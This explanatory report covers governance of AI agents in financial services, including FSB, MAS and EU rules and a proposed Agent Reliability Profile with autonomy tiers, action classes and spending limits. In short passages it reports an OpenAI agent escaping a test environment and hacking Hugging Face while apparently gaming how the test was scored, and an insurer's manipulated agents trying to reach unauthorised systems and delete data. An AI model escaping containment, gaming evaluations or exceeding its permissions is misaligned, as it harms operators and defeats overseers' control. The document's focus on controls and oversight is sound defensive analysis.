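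Comparing an agent to an employee misleads a manager who is deciding how much to trust the agent. An employee who has processed a thousand routine invoices well will probably ask a colleague about a strange one, but an agent with the same record may handle it as confidently as the others and get it wrong. An agent's abilities can also change overnight, which an employee's normally don't. The final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that an agent's actions and capabilities may change when it gets new tools or prompts.

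Employees and AI agents also differ in accountability. An employee who ignores a payment rule risks losing her job, which gives her a reason to follow it. A firm can shut an agent down, but the agent has no career to protect, so the firm has to enforce the rule in software and hold a manager responsible for the result.

### The incidents and comments before the change

The FSB said it strengthened the text because of comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks and controls that agents involve. CNA also mentions, as background to policymakers' concerns, a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The June draft came before that attack, so its limits on agents can't have been a response to it.

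The attack illustrates the FSB's new warning that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. A bank's agent would have different tools and a different task, but a bank that rewarded an agent for closing invoices quickly should still check whether the agent had found a way to close them without examining them.

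DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a smaller incident, closer to ordinary financial work, from a case study in the final report. A large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer discovered this during testing, which supports the FSB's advice to have staff attack an agent before customers or criminals can.

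Concern had been growing since the spring, and regulators stepped up their warnings after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that experts considered a serious cybersecurity challenge for banks, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The same article cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported actively using agents, including 23% who had moved beyond pilots. Most of these users were still running pilots, so supervisors had a chance to influence many projects before firms expanded them.

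In its letter of 21 July, the GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, welcomed the FSB's work and asked it to keep the practices proportionate and based on principles rather than detailed rules. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it strongly agreed with the approach. The bank's own controls for agents include minimal permissions, limits enforced while an agent is running, points at which the agent must involve a person, and circuit breakers.

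The final version gave the industry much of what it wanted. It remains voluntary, and each firm chooses its own approval triggers. Letting firms choose makes some sense, because a sum that is routine for JPMorganChase could ruin a small payment company. But a firm that profits from faster payments has a reason to set its triggers high. To challenge those triggers, a supervisor needs to know how many payments fall just below each one and how often those payments go wrong.

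### Singapore's draft guidelines

Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the FSB's work on AI, according to the FSB (2026). MAS had proposed its own AI risk guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines resemble the FSB's practices in several ways and, unlike the American guidance, cover generative AI and agents.

MAS proposed that each financial firm keep an inventory of its AI uses and assess them by impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance includes how much the firm lets the AI do without people. The firm would have to assess an agent that fetches an invoice differently from one that pays it, even if both ran on the same model and were equally complex. The firm would then choose controls to match each assessment, including testing, human oversight and monitoring.

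Assessing every use takes more work than assessing the underlying model once. A bank with 300 uses of the same language model would need 300 entries in its inventory, although it could assess the low-impact uses quickly. The inventory helps most when the model's provider announces a change, because the bank can immediately see which payments depend on the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest relevant duties cover only part of financial work. It classifies AI as high-risk if a lender uses it to assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, or if an insurer uses it to assess risks and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category explicitly excludes fraud detection systems. Supplier payments, corporate treasury and trading aren't on the high-risk list.

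This classification depends much more on a system's purpose than on its autonomy. Software that only recommends a credit score to a loan officer can be high-risk, while an agent that releases €48,000 to a supplier by itself usually isn't. The legislators prioritized people's access to essential services, and a refused mortgage can affect a family for years. But a treasury that used the Act's categories to decide how closely to supervise its agents would overlook some of the riskiest ones. Other EU laws still apply to those agents, including DORA, which requires financial firms to manage technology risks and report major incidents.

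Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. Providers and users generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is short for a loan dispute, since an applicant may not suspect unfair treatment until she learns that someone with a similar income was accepted. Even a log that the bank keeps for longer may not be enough to reconstruct the decision.

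Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest requirement, and a bank would learn more about its reviewers by testing them with planted errors.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). European banks therefore have more than a year to build the logs.

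### When a less explainable model may be worth using

The FSB's practices allow firms to use AI that they can't fully explain. Under them, where appropriate and feasible, firms should choose more explainable AI or consider compensating controls, such as closer human review or a narrower range of uses. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examined this choice in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors.

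Their argument begins with existing guidance on models. Much of it doesn't explicitly require explainability, but a bank can hardly document a model, defend its design and let independent staff challenge it without knowing how it works. Complex AI models are very difficult to understand this well. Techniques that try to explain their decisions afterwards can be inaccurate, or give quite different explanations for two similar cases. If supervisors insisted on a full explanation, banks might have to reject models that predict risks better. Poor predictions also endanger a bank, and the FSB likewise lists a weaker ability to detect cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI.

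Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to openly recognise the trade-off between a model's explainability and its performance. A bank could use a less explainable model if it performed better and the bank assessed and managed the risks properly. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the complex ones to certain types of risk. Or they could set an output floor, a minimum that applies however low the model's estimate is, much as a hard limit on payments applies whatever the system decides.

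This is a better approach than demanding explanations that may be false. But it depends on knowing that the complex model is better, and past data can be misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, a readable set of rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home. The researchers worried that a more accurate neural network had learned the same pattern where nobody could see it, so they decided against using the network on patients. Similarly, if staff have always checked transfers to a certain country by hand, a payment model could learn that those transfers are safe.

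The trade-off also doesn't exist everywhere. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simple, readable models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data, such as tables of incomes and past payments. A bank should therefore try a good simple model before it claims to need a complex one. This advice is less helpful for reading suppliers' letters, where no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a language model. The FSB's draft describes a bank that tested a machine-learning model and found substantial adverse outcomes. The bank postponed the model and kept its existing non-AI one, partly because the new model's complexity made it harder to assess.

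Compensating controls need evidence too, since a reviewer who sees only the agent's conclusion adds little. The FSB's draft notes that such controls are often temporary, until a firm fixes the underlying problem. But if the problem is in an outside provider's language model, the firm may never be able to fix it.

A hard limit is easier to evaluate, as an invented example shows. A company needs software to check letters that announce new bank details. A simple set of rules lets through forgeries that cost $400,000 a year. A language model halves that cost in tests, but it may have a hidden fault, such as a style of letter that always convinces it. Let h be the chance that a criminal finds the fault in a given year and H the loss before someone notices. If this happens at most once a year, the language model is the better choice when

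h × H < $200,000

The company doesn't know h, but it can reduce H by limiting how much it pays to newly changed accounts before a person confirms them.

| Most the hidden fault could cost | Language model is better if the yearly chance is below | Years without a failure needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | 149 |
| $1 million | 20% | 14 |
| $250,000 | 80% | 2 |
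| Under $200,000 | Any chance is acceptable | None |

With a limit below $200,000, the company can justify using the language model without knowing how likely the fault is. If the limit were much looser, it would need a longer record than any model will have, because the provider will replace the model first. This reasoning applies only to losses that the company can cap and afford. It doesn't help a bank that has refused someone a mortgage, because the applicant is still entitled to the reasons.

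## A proposed standard for stating what an agent may do

A limit on losses reassures a supervisor or a business partner only if they can check that it exists, that it works and that nobody has raised it. Each firm describes its agents in its own terms, so outsiders mostly have to trust the firm's account. In September 2026 Hsu and colleagues circulated a working draft that proposes a standard document for this purpose, the Agent Reliability Profile.

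### A claim that tests can disprove

A firm that issues a Profile claims that one particular agent works reliably at a stated tier of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. Hsu and colleagues write the scope of this claim as

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, and O is the setting, or "operational design domain", a term borrowed from self-driving cars. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and forbidden actions, and C is the set of controls. Tests or records can disprove any of these parts.

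| Part of the claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | The approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex |
| Setting | The agent carries on after leaving the setting it was tested for |
| Actions | The agent's login allows actions outside the permitted set |
| Controls | The documents describe a control that is missing from the running system |

The claim covers a deployed system, including its model version, instructions, tools, login permissions and responsible owner. A vendor's test results can support a Profile but can't replace one, because each firm chooses its own tools and permissions.

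A Profile also contains "floors", which are pass-or-fail conditions that good average results can't offset. For an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts, one floor is that it must not invent facts when drafting a case report.

The proposal leaves out explainability and fairness, so a Profile wouldn't tell an auditor why an agent made a particular payment.

### Five tiers and who takes over

Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue.

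| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | Nearest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | Not needed, since a person does the work | Assist or recommend |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's request | The person, who is in charge throughout | Assist |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person who approves | Act with approval |
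| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a listed hazard | A person, after a handoff | Act alone, with referrals |
| T4 | Works inside fixed limits without approval at the time | Software, which puts the system in a tested safe state and then notifies a person | Act alone, inside hard limits |

There is no separate tier for agents that only recommend actions. Hsu and colleagues place the alert-sorting agent, which recommends what to do with each alert, in T2 because it works through the whole case before an analyst approves the result. The list of permitted actions shows that it can't close the case itself.

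An agent gets the status U, for "unprofiled", if nobody has specified its limits or fallback. The firm must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or record that it accepts the high risk. This stops a firm from getting a favourable tier by leaving the difficult parts blank.

### Twelve kinds of action

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Action | Example | Reversibility |
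|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 | Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Write an email or report | Full |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Suggest escalating a case | Full |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Partial |
| A7 | Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
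| A8 | Transact within bounds | Hold a payment, block a card | Partial |
| **A9** | **Move funds** | **Release a wire transfer** | **Irreversible** |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds further risk |
| A12 | Delegate | Create another agent | Multiplies what the system can do |

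The classes after "move funds" include actions that could give an agent new powers. An agent that can't release money but can change permissions might be able to give itself permission to release it. Several agents can also work together to complete an action that none of them is allowed to complete alone, for example if one retrieves an invoice, another builds the payment and a third submits it. Hsu and colleagues would therefore test such a group as one system.

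The order works less well for supplier payments. Changing a supplier's bank details appears to fall under class A5, reversible updates to internal records, but if the new account belongs to a criminal, the firm may never recover the next payment. Class A9 also groups all payments together as irreversible, although a firm can dispute a card payment and usually can't recall a bank transfer. A Profile can record these differences, but the firm has to think of them. The firm should explicitly forbid changes to bank details instead of relying on the class.

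### Approval counts only if people really review

To place a system in T2, a firm must have an approval gate and show from its logs that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the system as T3, whatever its settings. This is one of their best ideas, because it makes the official classification reflect approval fatigue.

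A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, so the draft also suggests planting harmless errors, as Anthropic did. Software could insert a payment with two digits of the account number swapped. If the reviewer approved it, the software would block it before any money moved.

The draft sets no pass mark. To be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 90% of errors like the planted ones, a firm would need them to catch 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. With the same confidence, catching three out of three would show only that they catch at least about 37%. For a company with 500 supplier payments a month, 29 planted errors would equal about 6% of that month's payments. Reviewers who see that many errors may look harder than they would for real ones, which are rarer. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how reviewers respond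 to unusual cases in real work. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish people, with good reason, since a reviewer who fears for her job might start rejecting sound payments.

The T3 label also overstates what some of these systems can do. A T3 agent can detect when it needs help and ask for it, but a firm that expected people to approve everything may never have built that ability into its system. If the reviewers stop reading what they approve, the system has no working fallback, and U would be a more accurate label.

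American examiners may soon ask for similar evidence. Hsu and colleagues complain that SR 26-2 left a gap by excluding agents, but the OCC (2026) partly filled it on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Under the framework, they may classify risk by an agent's potential consequences, the agency a bank has transferred to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The framework creates no new duties for banks, but Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises them that they may need to provide evidence of the oversight they rely on, and that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether that oversight worked.

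### Why acting alone can be safer than weak supervision

Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human supervisor. People who watch a competent machine tend to become slow and disengaged, so the handoff at T3 may fail when the agent needs help.

In an invented example, a manufacturer's agent handles 6,000 supplier payments a year and gets 12 wrong, by €10,000 each on average. At T3, it asks for help with half of the 12. If the supervisor catches 13.6% of those, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, about 11 wrong payments still go out and cost €112,000. Even with a perfect supervisor, the manufacturer would lose €60,000, because the agent never asks about the other six.

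At T4, suppose that software checks every payment against the order and a list of verified accounts, and blocks anything above €5,000. If this stops nine of the 12 and limits the other three to €5,000 each, the loss is at most €15,000. (The blocked payments go to a clerk, which costs time.)

The checks produce this result, not the absence of a person. If the manufacturer put the same checks around the T3 agent, even an inattentive supervisor might catch one more error. The real argument for T4 is that firms neglect such checks when they believe someone is watching. Regulators also seem to be losing confidence in human oversight. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

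T4 also requires a safe state, and the right one depends on the work. A supplier payment can usually wait in a queue until morning, but payments between banks often can't, so a bank's agent needs a fallback that keeps making payments.

### Three levels of assurance

The form of a Profile stays the same, but the evidence behind it can be weaker or stronger.

| Level | Who tests the agent | What the firm may claim |
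|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Nobody. Software compiles the firm's documents and settings, and a named owner signs. | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2, validated | The firm, in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions we tested |
| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor, using the same tests | The same, tested by someone else |

Even a Level 1 Profile can be useful. If the firm's policy allows an agent only to read customer records but its login can change them, the software records the conflict. At Level 2, the firm finds out what the login can really do.

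The four parts of the claim can have different levels, and the Profile's headline level is the lowest of them. If an outside assessor has verified the controls but the firm has only asserted the setting, the headline is Level 1. This stops a firm from advertising the level of its best-tested part as if it applied to the whole claim.

A firm can also have its agent benchmarked by an independent assessor, who runs it in a shared test environment with hidden scenarios. The result allows comparisons between firms but gives no extra assurance about how the agent behaves in the firm's own systems, so it doesn't raise the level.

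A Profile expires after a fixed period, which is one month in both of the draft's full examples. Some changes end it earlier, including a new setting, a more consequential type of action, the loss of a critical control, new routes for delegating work between agents, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. The firm must then test again, though a minor change may need only a partial retest.

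### A separate claim for agent-building platforms

Some banks let staff build their own agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY's report that 20,000 employees are doing so. Writing thousands of separate Profiles would miss the main danger, which is that one faulty tool or overly broad login template could affect every agent at once.

The proposed standard includes a baseline Profile for the platform itself. In it, the bank claims that no agent can exceed a stated tier without passing a stated gate, that the software makes actions outside a permitted set unavailable, and that no session can reach data it isn't authorised to see. The platform must also record the permissions each session had. These claims cover only containment, not the quality of any agent's work.

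Each agent's own Profile can then refer to the platform's, which saves much testing. But one breach of the platform's limits voids every Profile that relies on the platform's. The bank would have to suspend all those agents or run them without valid Profiles, giving managers a strong reason to classify the breach as something less serious. An outside assessor should therefore decide what counts as a breach.

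### A Profile for an agent that pays suppliers

None of the draft's worked examples lets an agent move money. Its payments example is a T2 agent that investigates problem payments but may not release any. Routine supplier payments aren't among the draft's 52 candidate settings either, though Hsu and colleagues call that list preliminary.

The following Profile is constructed for illustration. It covers an agent that releases small supplier payments for the manufacturer.

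| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tier | T4. If the agent can't continue, the payment stays in the queue and software notifies a clerk. |
| Setting | Euro invoices from existing suppliers for goods with a purchase order, paid by ordinary bank transfer |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, orders and delivery records (A1); match them (A2); add notes (A5); hold payments (A8); release payments of up to €5,000 (A9) |
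| Forbidden actions | Add suppliers or change their bank details; send instant or RTGS payments; write to suppliers (A7); change permissions or limits (A11); create or instruct other agents (A12) |
| Checks before release | Separate deterministic software confirms that the invoice, order and delivery match within 2% and that a person has verified the account. |
| Spending limits | €5,000 per payment, €10,000 per supplier per week and €50,000 per day in total. The software reserves each amount before it releases the payment. |
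| Other controls | The agent can't read passwords or edit logs. A clerk can stop it at any time and compares its payments with the bank statement every morning. |
| Floors | In tests, no payment to an unverified account and no second payment of the same invoice |
| Assurance | Level 2, with an outside assessor verifying the spending limits |
| Validity | One month |
| Events that void it | A new model version, instruction or tool; a higher limit; a new country or currency; access to suppliers' bank details; a disabled check; a new owner; any payment outside the limits |

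The €48,000 invoice for machine parts exceeds the limit, so the agent would hold it and a clerk would arrange the payment. The ban on unverified accounts would stop the agent from acting on the forged letter. The manufacturer can't lose more than €50,000 in a day through this agent, as long as the limits work. The agent could still pay for goods that arrived broken, since a delivery record may show only that a box arrived.

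Some of these controls resemble ones banks already use. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks restrict their internal agents' credentials, prevent the agents from accessing passwords and records, and limit how long they can work. Its sources also described backup plans for when a bank has to shut an agent down. The manufacturer also needs a backup plan for when the Profile becomes void.

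A Profile doesn't enforce any of this. Either the payment software has to apply the limits, or another system has to check each action against them as it happens, as in Singapore's SAFR model.

### Untested, and perhaps too expensive for small banks

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that there are no published results from live use of Profiles. They propose five phases of work, the first of which is to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They would reconsider the project if Level 1 Profiles cost too much or didn't help anyone make decisions. The plan is reasonable, but the method for planting errors comes from a working-group paper that outsiders can get only on request, which makes one of the draft's best ideas hard to check.

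Cost is a bigger problem for a small bank. With 20 agents and monthly expiry, it would renew 240 Profiles a year, which would take 120 working days at half a day each. By contrast, FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC has confirmed community banks don't have to validate their models every year. Hsu and colleagues reply that software can produce the lower levels cheaply and that small banks could rely on shared benchmarks for agents they can't test themselves. Software could plausibly do this for an inventory. Shared benchmarks help less, since Hsu and colleagues expect benchmarking to be the most expensive part and a shared test can't reveal that a bank gave its own agent the wrong login.

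Profiles also describe a system at one moment, but agents keep changing. The draft addresses this with expiry dates, monitoring and the list of changes that void a Profile, and states that some risk remains between tests. The list works only if the firm learns of each change, so the manufacturer should also rerun a set of old invoices every morning to detect changes nobody reported. Those reruns wouldn't catch every problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed, which might happen if criminals learned which invoices it pays without question.

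Finally, the organisation behind the proposal could benefit from it. Three of the six authors are affiliated with MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes AI benchmarks. MLCommons (2025) had already published a prototype framework for testing whether agents perform specific tasks reliably. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), MLCommons said that its financial working group, which Hsu co-chairs, was developing standard benchmarks for agents, and urged the FSB to prioritise such evaluations. If supervisors came to expect Profiles, demand for those benchmarks would probably grow.

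Hsu and colleagues reply that MLCommons' non-profit status mitigates commercial conflicts, and that firms could use any software that meets the standard. MLCommons adds that a neutral body can spread the cost of tests across the sector. These points are fair, but non-profits also want influence and funding, and many of MLCommons' more than 125 members and partners are technology companies. The conflict would matter less if MLCommons kept the standard open and let unrelated organisations run the benchmarks and judge the results. In 2025, Feng and colleagues had similarly suggested that government agencies or non-profits certify that an agent does not exceed a particular level of autonomy.

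Banks seem to want such a document. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that two American bank associations asked a federal standards agency for a "nutrition label" that gives basic information about every agent and more about risky ones. The Responsible AI Institute may produce a rival standard first. It is launching a bank-led initiative, chaired by a NatWest executive, to develop a shared approach to autonomous finance. Two competing vocabularies would weaken the main benefit of a standard.

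### Earning autonomy payment by payment

Others would base an agent's autonomy on its record. Gupta, in *Agentic Payments Turn Proof Into Competitive Advantage*, argues that every decision a person accepts, changes or rejects widens what agents can safely do unsupervised, and that success with low-risk repairs can justify moving on to riskier ones. He is an executive at Volante, which sells payment agents that work this way. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, also automatically reduces an agent's autonomy when its measured performance gets worse.

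The idea is sensible, but an error-free record has to be long before it supports a low error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n payments in a row without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives e ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies it to the manufacturer's 500 payments a month.

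| Payments without an error | Time needed | Error rate not ruled out | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Half a day | 25.9% | About 1,550 |
| 300 | Under three weeks | 1% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 6 months | 0.1% | 6 |
| 30,000 | 5 years | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the 25.9% figure to show how little ten clean approvals prove. An agent also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 payments without an error. A single error needn't restart the count, though, because one error in about 4,700 payments supports the same 0.1% limit as none in 3,000.

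The calculation assumes that the payments are independent and that future ones will resemble past ones. A hundred monthly invoices from the same cleaning company provide much less evidence than a hundred from different suppliers. A record with routine invoices doesn't carry over to unusual ones, so Gupta's step from low-risk to high-risk work needs new evidence.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that a firm watching an agent under review learns the agent's failure rate with review, but needs to know the rate without it. If clerks correct 20 proposals before release, the bank statement may show no errors. The manufacturer's record should therefore count every wrong proposal, including those that a person or the checking software stopped. The manufacturer must also check a random sample of the payments that nobody questioned, because a payment can be wrong without anyone complaining.

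Measured performance and a Profile can be used together. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes letting an agent earn authority below a fixed ceiling. Past error rates can help decide how much work the agent gets, but they don't serve as the security boundary, because an attacker can still manipulate an agent that has behaved well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly allows standing permissions based on reputation for routine, reversible tasks, but stricter ones that adapt to the risk when the stakes are high.

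For the manufacturer, the €5,000 limit could be the ceiling. The agent might start with payments of up to €500 and earn higher limits through its record. After 3,000 payments without an error, six wrong payments a year at €5,000 each would cost at most €30,000. If the manufacturer then raised the ceiling to €50,000, the same error rate could cost €300,000 a year. To bring that back down to €30,000, the agent would need 30,000 payments without an error. That would take five years, and the model is unlikely to be in use that long.
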